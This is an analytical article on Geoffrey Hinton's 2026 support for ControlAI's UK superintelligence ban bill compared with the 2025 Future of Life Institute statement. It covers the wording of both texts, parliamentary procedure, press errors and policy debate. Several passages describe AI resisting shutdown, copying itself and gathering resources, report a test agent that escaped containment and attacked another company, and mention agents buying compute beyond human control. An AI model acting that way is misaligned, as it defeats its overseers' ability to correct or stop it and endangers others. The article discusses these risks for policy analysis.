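# Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 call for a superintelligence ban compared with the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

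## Who is Geoffrey Hinton, and which two campaigns did he support?

In October 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed the Statement on Superintelligence, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on building AI that outperforms all humans. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI is safe and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026 newspapers reported that Hinton was calling on government to ban superintelligence, after he issued two sentences supporting a UK bill that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. He again objected to building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, which raises the question of whether the second call adds anything to the first.

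Hinton, who is British-Canadian, is known for his work on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to identify objects in photographs. Google bought their start-up the next year, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, and Hinton then split his time between the company and the University of Toronto. He and two other researchers won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. Earlier in his career, he helped create the Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns the statistical patterns in its data, as the Russian news site Вести.ru notes in *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества*.

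Hinton left Google in 2023 because he wanted to talk about AI safety without weighing the effect on Google's business. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that". He said the company had acted very responsibly, but that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

Press coverage usually calls him the "godfather of AI", and a University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, described him as the world's most-cited computer scientist. Hinton thinks the press gives him too much credit, and told Zhao (2025) that AI would have developed only a week or two later without him. His reputation rests on his knowledge of how AI systems learn, so his view that nobody yet knows how to control much stronger ones carries more weight than any view he has on how to draft a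 statute.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

In the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the term means AI that would do "significantly" better than every human at "essentially all cognitive tasks". Such a system would have to beat the best specialist in nearly every kind of mental work, including science, programming, strategy and persuasion. A chess program doesn't qualify because it beats every human only at chess, and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't because some people still do better at many of the thousands of tasks it handles.

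Some researchers think this could happen soon. Yoshua Bengio, a fellow Turing Award winner who also signed the October statement, said at its launch that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years", which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In February 2026, Lord Leong, a UK government whip, told the House of Lords that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament transcript, 2026).

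Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Even without malice, a system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. For similar reasons, it may copy itself or gather resources. People can usually step in with present systems, but they might not be able to with one that plans better than its overseers. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced ControlAI's bill, told Parliament that a superintelligence would be capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported.

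OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 an autonomous agent it was testing escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, the agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. Hugging Face detected and contained the agent, which was far from superintelligent. This small-scale case supports the claim that developers can lose track of their systems, but leaves open whether anyone could stop a stronger one.

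### The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that began work in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Anthony Aguirre is its president and chief executive, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is its founder and chair, according to the institute's *Our people*. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million. It employs policy staff for Washington, Brussels and London, but the public knows it mainly for its open letters. It drafted one in 2018 that called for laws against lethal autonomous weapons, and another in March 2023 that asked developers to pause their largest AI experiments.

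The institute used the same method for the October statement. It wrote a very short text, launched it with famous signatories and opened it to everyone, and tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025. The first signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Such a coalition is possible because a one-sentence text leaves the signatories little to disagree about, but a text that short cannot specify how a prohibition would work.

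The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. The launch release, by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (the institute's website now carries it under a date in March 2026), gives three figures:

- 5% supported the present state of unregulated development
- 73% supported robust regulation
- 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

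Tegmark's summary was that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure appears to be everyone outside the 5%, which would include undecided people and those content with development under rules. The 64% better measures support for what Hinton signed.

ControlAI is smaller, newer and more focused on legislation. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a non-profit that develops policy, runs campaigns and influences policymakers, with one legal entity in the UK and another in the US. Its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register lists donations as its main source of funds for 2025.

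ControlAI works mainly through private briefings, in which its staff contact lawmakers one by one, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author reported that about three full-time advisers had recruited 125 UK signatories between December 2024 and May 2026, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and didn't already support it went on to sign. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare, so their praise for the campaign's efficiency should be treated with some caution. The count is easier to trust because the signatories are public.

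The 125 lawmakers called superintelligent AI a danger to national and global security and asked for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The text they signed does not mention a prohibition, so signing it did not amount to supporting a ban. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would be formal recognition of the threat, "with guardrails put in place", along with investment in British AI.

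Hinton was not among ControlAI's backers at the end of 2025. That December, California Insider corrected an article that had wrongly described him and Bengio as supporters of ControlAI's global campaign. Nine months later, he spoke in favor of the group's bill. His association with the group was new, though he already held that opinion.

### How a private member's bill works

lgonza and the co-author also counted meetings with ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025 they found at least 530 between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one for ControlAI. A group with so little access to ministers has good reason to work through ordinary members of Parliament, and the private member's bill is those members' own route to legislation.

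In the UK, ministers introduce almost all the bills that become law, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. A private member's bill comes from an MP or a peer who is not a minister. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* lists three kinds in the House of Commons. Twenty MPs chosen by lottery at the start of each session may introduce ballot bills, which get priority for debating time. Any MP may introduce a presentation bill, without a speech or a debate. The third kind is the Ten Minute Rule bill.

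Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP gets ten minutes to argue for a new bill on a Tuesday or Wednesday, just after ministers' questions, when the chamber is likely to be busy. One opponent may reply at similar length. The House then decides whether the bill may be introduced, usually without a vote if nobody objects, but this doesn't mean it approves the bill's contents. If the House agrees, the MP carries a "dummy bill" to the clerk's table and names a Friday for the next debate, and the bill joins a queue (Hansard Society, *Private Members' Bills*, 2019). Sobel spoke on Tuesday 8 September 2026, and the Ten Minute Rule is the only one of the three routes that fits a speech on a Tuesday.

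Most such bills die in the queue. The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays a session, about 65 hours in all, and on the first seven of them ballot bills have priority. A bill that does reach the floor faces several further obstacles:

- Speeches have no time limit in practice, so one or two opponents can talk until the sitting ends at 2.30pm.
- Supporters can force an end to the debate only with the votes of at least 100 MPs, on a day when most MPs are in their constituencies.
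- After 2.30pm a single objection stops any bill that the House has not debated, and the objection often comes from the government.
- A bill that requires new public spending needs a "money resolution", which only the government can propose. ControlAI's bill would set up monitoring powers, so it would probably need one.

MPs and peers introduced more than 2,500 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 became law, or about one in 23. Three-quarters of those were ballot bills, and only five were Ten Minute Rule bills. Without government backing, Sobel's bill has very little chance of becoming law in its present form.

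MPs use the procedure anyway, mainly to put an argument before the House and to press ministers. In 2018 a single MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a private member's bill against "upskirting" (taking photographs under someone's clothing without consent), and the government then brought in its own law. Private members' bills have also made larger changes, though not recently. In 1967 they legalised abortion in Great Britain and decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales.

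ControlAI's bill already has a full text, which is unusual at this early stage. An MP needs little more than a title to introduce a bill, and some private members' bills are never published in full, according to the UK Parliament website. ControlAI wrote its draft with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It published the draft on 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech, as MLex reported in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Anyone can therefore check clause by clause what Hinton was supporting, which isn't possible with the one-sentence October statement.

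### Pause, moratorium, conditional prohibition and permanent ban

Four terms recur in this debate, and writers often swap them. They differ mainly in what brings the restriction to an end.

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, which Hinton dismissed at the time as "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune, 2023).

A moratorium suspends an activity for longer, until a set date or until governments reach an agreement, with the expectation that work may resume. The Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the debate and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

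The October statement calls for a conditional prohibition, which has no end date. It stays in force until its lifting conditions are met, and if they are never met, it never ends. Developers can wait for a pause to expire, but a conditional prohibition ends only when someone shows that the conditions hold.

A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, though a later legislature can still repeal it. US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation in September 2026 that combined two of the four: a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

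The October statement has been called both a ban and a moratorium. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used "ban" in the headline and mentioned the safety condition only in the first sentence. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, called it a moratorium in its newsletter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's description is too mild, because the text asks for a prohibition, though he is right that its signatories can imagine lifting it. Eleven months later the Daily Mail, in the Russian translation that ИноСМИ published as *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026), reported that Hinton had called on the government to ban the development of superintelligent systems. Bloomberg's headline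 and the Daily Mail's report make the two demands look the same.

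## What did the October 2025 statement ask for?

The October 2025 statement is a single 30-word sentence. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute put a paragraph of context above the sentence on the statement's website. News reports reworded the sentence from the first day, so its exact wording is the most reliable guide to what Hinton signed.

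### The sentence, clause by clause

"Prohibition" suggests a law. An AI company can promise to hold back, but only an authority with power over all developers can impose a prohibition. The term could cover a national statute, a treaty, or a licensing system that refuses every applicant.

"Development" means that the prohibition would cover building a superintelligence as well as releasing one. A system that can escape its developers is dangerous even before its release. Bloomberg missed this point when it described a ban lasting until the technology "can be deployed safely". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported a call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence, and Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* used a similar phrase. These versions describe a much larger ban, because almost any advance in general-purpose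 AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. The statement's sentence sets no boundary between developing superintelligence and the ordinary AI research that comes before it, so anyone drafting a law would have to draw one.

The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for lifting the prohibition, but not sufficient. A government could keep the prohibition for another reason after both are met without contradicting the statement.

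Both conditions must be met, so the public could keep the prohibition in place by withholding support, even if every AI scientist thought superintelligence safe. In the institute's press release, Hardin loosened the safety condition, writing that the prohibition would last until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable". The statement Hinton signed requires broad agreement among scientists that development will be safe, but Hardin's version doesn't specify who decides. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) then quoted Hardin's version as if it came from the open letter.

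The sentence has no addressee, legal instrument, penalties or start date. Journalists treated it as addressed to AI companies. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* described the letter as "squarely aimed at tech giants" such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, and Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, presented it as a call on AI labs to halt. Since a lab can halt its own work but cannot prohibit its rivals', the natural reading is that the signatories were addressing governments, though they named none.

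### The context paragraph

The statement's introductory paragraph says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". It distinguishes these tools from superintelligence, which many leading companies have said they want to build within the coming decade. The signatories were therefore not asking for all work on AI to stop.

The statement lists harms ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, to national security risks and possible human extinction. People who agree on little else could therefore support it for different reasons. Max Tegmark described some of those reasons in November 2025, in a podcast debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He said Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the US military, regarded loss of control as a security threat, whether a foreign power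 or a machine overthrew the government. He also said that Steve Bannon feared American workers would come to live on handouts, and that religious leaders were concerned about human dignity.

The paragraph ends by saying that the statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A minister who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh at her, and a public list of respected names gives her less reason to expect that. But opposing a "rush" is milder than calling for a prohibition, since people who only want slower work and more testing also oppose a rush. In the dispute that followed, critics mostly attacked the call for a prohibition, while defenders mostly defended the aim of creating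 common knowledge.

### Launch, signatories and signature counts

The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, as its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* confirms. The press release is dated March 2026 and the institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025, but neither is the launch date.

The statement's front page listed Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell first, ahead of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson and Bannon. Other signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser on AI; and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. By the end of October, the institute counted eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of the US Congress among the signatories. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic,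 Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, although their employers were trying to build what the statement sought to prohibit. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

Signature counts differ, partly because reporters counted only prominent people at first. RTHK reported more than 700 names on launch day, and Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reported more than 800. Anyone could sign online, and the total passed 15,000 that same day and had reached almost 65,000 by the institute's October newsletter. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. If that figure is right, about nine in ten of the signatures arrived in the first weeks.

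The institute's list of open letters, however, shows 134,015 signatures, nearly twice as many. The list has no date or explanation of the gap. It may be a newer count, or it may include signatures that the statement's website leaves out, so "more than 70,000" is the safest figure for the present total. The institute says it confirms signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them. For signatures it marks as verified, it has also contacted the person or found a public declaration. These checks make invented names less likely, but the petition still doesn't measure public opinion, because it doesn't count people who disagree.

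The launch material includes no comment from Hinton. The press release quotes 11 signatories, including Bengio and Russell, but only names Hinton. His October position therefore has to be inferred from the sentence itself. Other signatories explained what they took it to mean, but their explanations conflict, so none can be taken as his.

### A ban, or a safety requirement?

In the institute's press release, Russell called the statement a safety requirement, not a ban, while Tegmark said experts "want to ban it". The campaign's sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, included a ready-made post for supporters that called for a ban on "reckless development", though the word "reckless" does not appear in the statement.

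Russell and Tegmark disagree less than they seem to. A law against selling untested medicines is both a ban and a safety requirement, and which term people prefer depends largely on whether they expect anyone to pass the test. In the November debate, Tegmark came close to Russell's description when he proposed an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether drug companies may sell new medicines. An AI company would have to show, with numbers, that its system was safe enough, and independent experts with no financial stake would judge the evidence. Tegmark also cited nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban on superintelligence, and Tegmark did not dispute it.

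The signatories asked for something stricter than licensing. Under licensing, a company can win approval on its own, as a drug company does with trials of its product. The October prohibition would be lifted only with broad agreement among scientists and strong public support, which no single company can deliver. At the close of the debate, Ball correctly remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

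The signatories also disagreed about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio wrote about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he would like the prohibition to end one day. Moore called building it immoral and unnecessary. A later signatory, in Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, described the statement as a call for a pause. He had held back from earlier petitions but signed this one to "buy time" for research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, insisted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement was not a call to pause anything now.

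### Calling for a prohibition without a plan

Dean Ball was the statement's most persistent critic. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said any version with the details filled in would not "feel nice to sign".

Ball argued that a prohibition would have to hold worldwide, or a country outside it would build superintelligence first. He also thought that nobody could show superintelligence to be safe without building at least part of it, so somebody would need permission to build. That permission would go to what he called a "sanctioned venue and institution", in practice a consortium of governments. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his conclusion that, since governments already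 have armies, police and a monopoly on legitimate violence, also giving them sole control of superintelligence would be "the worst possible way" to build it.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That label is wrong, since the context paragraph begins by welcoming AI tools. Zvi also pointed out that Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon, so he should expect a ban on superintelligence to restrict almost nothing for years. But this reply depends on Zvi's narrow reading, in which the prohibition covers only actions with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. Somebody would have to judge that chance, and the sentence doesn't specify how. The reply is also weaker now, because in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that those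 companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, even a narrow prohibition could soon affect real projects.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the signatories, arguing that people can first declare that they care about something and work out specific plans once they know how many others agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed on the same understanding and said that the statement was not "an actual detailed policy proposal". Ball accepted that a comparison with the movement to abolish slavery made some sense. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain call never to build superintelligence, but the "until proven safe" element worried him.

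Alexander's defence supports the aim of creating common knowledge better than it supports the sentence itself, because the signatories asked for a prohibition as well as expressing concern. Anyone who thinks every workable prohibition would be worse than none has a good reason not to sign, however much they share the worry. Alexander challenged Ball more strongly when he asked why the world body Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Zvi similarly complained that Ball and Krishnan recognised only two options, a race or an unchecked global authority, and chose the race.

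Tegmark answered that people demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that lawmakers settled the details later. In the November debate he called the statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature", arguing that broad agreement creates the political will for experts to draft the details. Ball objected that child labour laws are far easier to enforce than a superintelligence ban would be. Zvi doubted that the difference mattered.

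The child labour analogy shows that a movement can reasonably name its goal before it has a statute, but it gives no assurance about what the statute will require. A country can outlaw child labour on its own, and the law still achieves most of its purpose if some factories break it. One successful breach of a superintelligence ban could defeat the ban's purpose, so enforcers would need much more intrusive powers than a factory inspector has. Ball's objection is about those powers, and the history of child labour does not resolve it.

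Ball also worried about who would capture such a regulator. He imagined a future model that was good for science but put people out of work. A panel that had to decide only whether the model would take over the world would approve it, he said, but a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block it. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and suggested starting with one light requirement, that companies make a quantitative case that their system will not overthrow the US government. The statement gives Ball's worry some support, since its list of harms begins with economic obsolescence.

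Ball would have relied more on the courts and on standards that develop with experience. When he said that a company is liable for the damage it causes, Tegmark asked whom it would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that liability fails in that case, but he put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if AI stays unregulated. Much of their disagreement about implementation comes from this gap, and better drafting would not resolve it. A powerful world authority looks like the greater danger if the risk is 0.01%, and Ball did name tyranny as his nightmare, but almost any authority that works looks better than none if the risk is 90%.

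Some researchers have since tried to write the missing plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the October statement and describe what such a prohibition could look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Their agreement has a council that begins with the United States and China, and it limits the total number of calculations a developer may use to train a model:

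- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Below 10²², developers are free to train as they like.

Governments would also track advanced AI chips and restrict some research. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The plan shows that the terms of a prohibition can be specified, but it also supports Ball's prediction that the details would be hard to sign. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both already public in 2025, took roughly four and five times the upper limit to train, respectively, so a developer could not legally train their equivalents again. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries more. Contrary to Ball's forecast, no government laboratory would end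 up as the only builder of superintelligence, because the council would halt development rather than take it over. The council would still decide who may train large models.

Ball's view has since changed. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed the employees' letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes him as saying that he did not know whether a slowdown would be needed, but that having no plan for one "would be negligent". He added that an arrangement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he described, in a later essay, AI agents that could earn money and buy their own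 computing power beyond human control. He still does not support the October statement, since the employees asked for the means to slow down and not for a prohibition, but he now wants governments to prepare the kind of coordination whose dangers he had stressed nine months earlier.

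## What exactly did Hinton say in September 2026?

Hinton's statement in support of the ControlAI bill was two sentences long. He said it would be "very foolish" to develop superintelligence now, without scientific consensus that it can be developed "safely and controllably". He added that losing control of an AI more intelligent than people could be catastrophic and even lead to human extinction. He did not use the words "ban" or "prohibit", or mention Parliament, Britain or the bill. The demand for a ban came from the bill and from newspaper headlines.

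### How the statement reached the press

By May 2026 ControlAI had a draft of the bill on its website, with a note that lawmakers would soon introduce it. Sobel later announced in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, that he would table a bill in September. He mentioned warnings from unnamed Nobel Prize winners and quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, but did not name Hinton.

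On Monday 7 September ControlAI issued a statement with the draft bill attached, which MLex summarised shortly before noon GMT. The Times and the Daily Mail quoted Hinton the same day. By the evening, Вести.ru had quoted The Times's report in Russian, and ИноСМИ had translated the whole Daily Mail article into Russian.

Sobel introduced the bill on Tuesday, and the Commons timetable confirms that he used the Ten Minute Rule (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the same day that the government would not support the bill.

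Hinton probably did not give an interview. Two newspapers printed the same words on the day ControlAI launched its bill, and the Daily Mail described them as a statement in support of the bill. The Daily Mail's only other quotation from Hinton, about resisting people in the technology industry who say AI should not be regulated at all, was from the year before. A reporter who had just spoken to him would have had little need for an old remark. The most likely explanation is that ControlAI sent the newspapers a quotation Hinton had approved, but MLex's summary of ControlAI's statement doesn't mention him, so the quotation may have gone out separately.

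Hinton's quotation was supplied rather than given in an interview, so it leaves open whether he had read the bill, agreed with its penalties, or still thought the public should have a say.

### Errors in the coverage

Hinton said that humanity could die out if people lost control of an AI more intelligent than themselves, but he gave no probability. The headline on ИноСМИ's translation wrongly presented this as a forecast that humanity will die out. The Russian versions also sharpened his tone, with "very foolish" becoming "extremely reckless" in ИноСМИ's translation and "extremely unwise" in the report by Вести.ru.

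The Daily Mail presented separate remarks by Hinton and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an exchange. It quoted Altman telling the US Senate in May 2025 that European-style regulation would be disastrous, and followed this with Hinton's remark from the previous year. Hinton was arguing then for regulation, which is a much weaker demand than a ban.

Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill to Parliament, as Pinsent Masons correctly reported. Some coverage wrongly said it was being presented to the Labour Party. That mistake makes the bill look like a proposal for party policy, or even a measure the governing party backed, when Labour ministers had declined to support it.

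Reports also disagreed about what British lawmakers were supporting. The Daily Mail said that more than 135 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, while Вести.ru said that more than 130 backed the bill. The Daily Mail was right, since the campaign's supporters had signed only the call for binding regulation. A letter sent a week after the launch is a better measure of support for the bill. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly half the number newspapers gave for the campaign, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's proposal (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

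The Daily Mail added to this confusion by quoting the campaign statement beside its account of the bill. In the quoted passage, the campaign praises specialised AI for science and medicine and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) had quoted the same passage nine months earlier. A reader could easily mistake the passage for a description of the bill, which goes much further.

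California Insider also had to correct what Friedman's article said about Hinton. ControlAI's campaign page had mentioned him only as a signatory of a different text, a statement by the Center for AI Safety. Treating a signature on one text as support for another also makes it easy to confuse Hinton's positions in October 2025 and September 2026.

Headlines over the following days were no more consistent. Wood's *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (2026) described Hinton as asking for a slowdown, while The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reported his doubts about a different policy.

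### The two texts side by side

Hinton's September sentences share their central phrases with the sentence he signed in October 2025, but he used those phrases for a different purpose.

| | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main point | A call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Developing superintelligence now would be "very foolish" |
| Who must agree | Scientists, in "broad scientific consensus" | Scientists, in a "scientific consensus" |
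| On what | That it "will be done safely and controllably" | That it can be developed "safely and controllably" |
| The public | "Strong public buy-in" is also required | Not mentioned |
| Harm named | None in the sentence itself; the paragraph above it lists many | Loss of control, which could lead to extinction |
| Authorship | The Future of Life Institute wrote it and Hinton signed it | Newspapers quoted it as Hinton's own words |

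The September quotation and the October 2025 statement both use "controllably", a rare word, after "safely" in a clause about what scientists agree on. Whoever drafted the quotation, whether Hinton or someone writing for his approval, probably had the October sentence in mind.

Hinton's remarks have much less in common with the language of the campaign for the bill. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls such systems "threat actors". Both treat superintelligence mainly as a danger to national security. Hinton did not mention national security, although the bill depends on it.

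Hinton was also more cautious than Sobel, the bill's sponsor, who wrote in PoliticsHome that if anyone builds a superintelligence with something like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". Hinton said only that scientists have not agreed that control is possible. Someone who thinks there is a fair chance of controlling superintelligence could accept Hinton's statement and reject Sobel's.

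In September Hinton also gave narrower grounds, citing only the loss of control, while the October statement's introductory paragraph lists many harms. He may still have cared about the others, since a two-sentence quotation has little room for more than the reason its author thinks most important. Extinction is also the risk that ControlAI campaigns about.

The same caution applies to public buy-in, which Hinton did not mention in September. His silence is no evidence that he had changed his mind, because he did not withdraw his signature from the October 2025 statement or say that public support no longer mattered. He was explaining why it would be wrong to build superintelligence now, and one missing safeguard is enough to show that. He was not listing the conditions for lifting a ban, so his remarks do not imply that scientists alone could settle the matter.

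### "Will be done" and "can be developed"

The change from "will" to "can" is the only difference between the two safety clauses that could alter their meaning. Saying that something can be done safely means that a safe way of doing it exists. Saying that it will be done safely also predicts that the people who do it will use that way. The prediction is the stronger claim, because a safe way to develop superintelligence could exist without being used.

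Suppose researchers find a reliable way to control a superintelligence, but it doubles the time needed to build one. Scientists might then agree that superintelligence can be developed safely, but expect several companies to skip the method in order to finish first. This would satisfy the September wording but not the October wording, which also requires agreement about what developers will do. Scientists would therefore also have to judge whether inspections, penalties and treaties were strong enough to make developers use the method.

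The change of verb is weak evidence that Hinton had lowered his standard, because people swap the two verbs without noticing. A Bloomberg reporter and an MP each made a similar change without trying to weaken the demand. The reporter loosely summarized the October statement as "can be deployed safely". In December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), the MP told colleagues that Hinton and Bengio wanted a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence "can be done safely".

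In ordinary speech, "can" often carries much of the meaning of "will". A parent who asks whether a child can get home safely wants to know what is likely to happen, not whether a safe route exists. Hinton's second sentence suggests that he meant "can" this way, because he went on to warn about actually losing control, which could happen through haste or carelessness even if a safe method were known. A press quotation doesn't justify the close reading of a single verb that a statute would, particularly when Hinton had signed the stricter version eleven months earlier and never disowned it.

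### Did Hinton himself call for a ban?

In September 2026, Hinton did not call for a ban in his own words, though he had signed a statement calling for a prohibition in October 2025. The Daily Mail said in its headline that he was calling on the government to ban the development of superintelligent systems, but in the article it reported only his two sentences and that he had issued them in support of the bill.

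People can think something foolish without wanting the state to forbid it. Most think it foolish to cross an ocean alone in a rowing boat, for example, but few want a law against it. Hinton's second sentence brings him much closer to calling for a ban, because the rower risks only his own life, while a company that loses control of a superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Even so, a person could accept both sentences and prefer licensing, strict liability or a voluntary halt by the companies. Hinton's words lead to a ban only if one adds that nothing less would be enough, and he left that step to the bill.

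Other supporters of the bill were more explicit. The broadcaster Stephen Fry, in an endorsement that ControlAI published, urged MPs to introduce "ControlAI's Bill as a Private Member's Bill". Hinton's quotation alone doesn't show that he was talking about legislation. The evidence that he endorsed the bill is the Daily Mail's description of why he spoke, since Вести.ru noted only that his warning came a day before the bill reached Parliament. The Daily Mail's description is believable, given that his words appeared in two newspapers on the day of the launch, but it is weaker evidence than a signature.

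If he did endorse the bill, as seems likely, he is committed to some parts of it more than to others. Similarly, MPs vote on a bill's general principle at second reading, the first full debate, and many vote in favour while planning to amend the details later.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* opens by describing itself as a measure "to prohibit the development, deployment, and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Nobody who opposes a legal prohibition could sincerely support that principle, so it is fair to say that Hinton favoured a ban in the UK in September 2026, as long as this is presented as a description of his position rather than his wording.

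His support for monitoring and restricting precursors is less certain. ControlAI lists this among the bill's purposes on the first page, and MLex included it in a summary of a few lines, so Hinton very probably knew of it. He may still think the draft restricts too much or too little research. He said nothing in September that shows a view on the offences, fines and prison terms, which are a matter for lawyers.

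One could also infer that Hinton found the bill acceptable overall. The draft had been public for months, he must have expected ControlAI to use his name to promote the whole text, and he attached no reservation. Someone with his reputation has some duty to check what he is promoting, and he should have said so if he thought a major part of the bill harmful. But this doesn't show that he would defend every clause, and it would be wrong to quote one as his opinion.

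In September 2026, Hinton said that building superintelligence now would be foolish. Sobel and ControlAI proposed the law that would stop it. Irving had made a similar judgement, saying that the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet, and Sobel wrote that his bill "gives legs to this plan".

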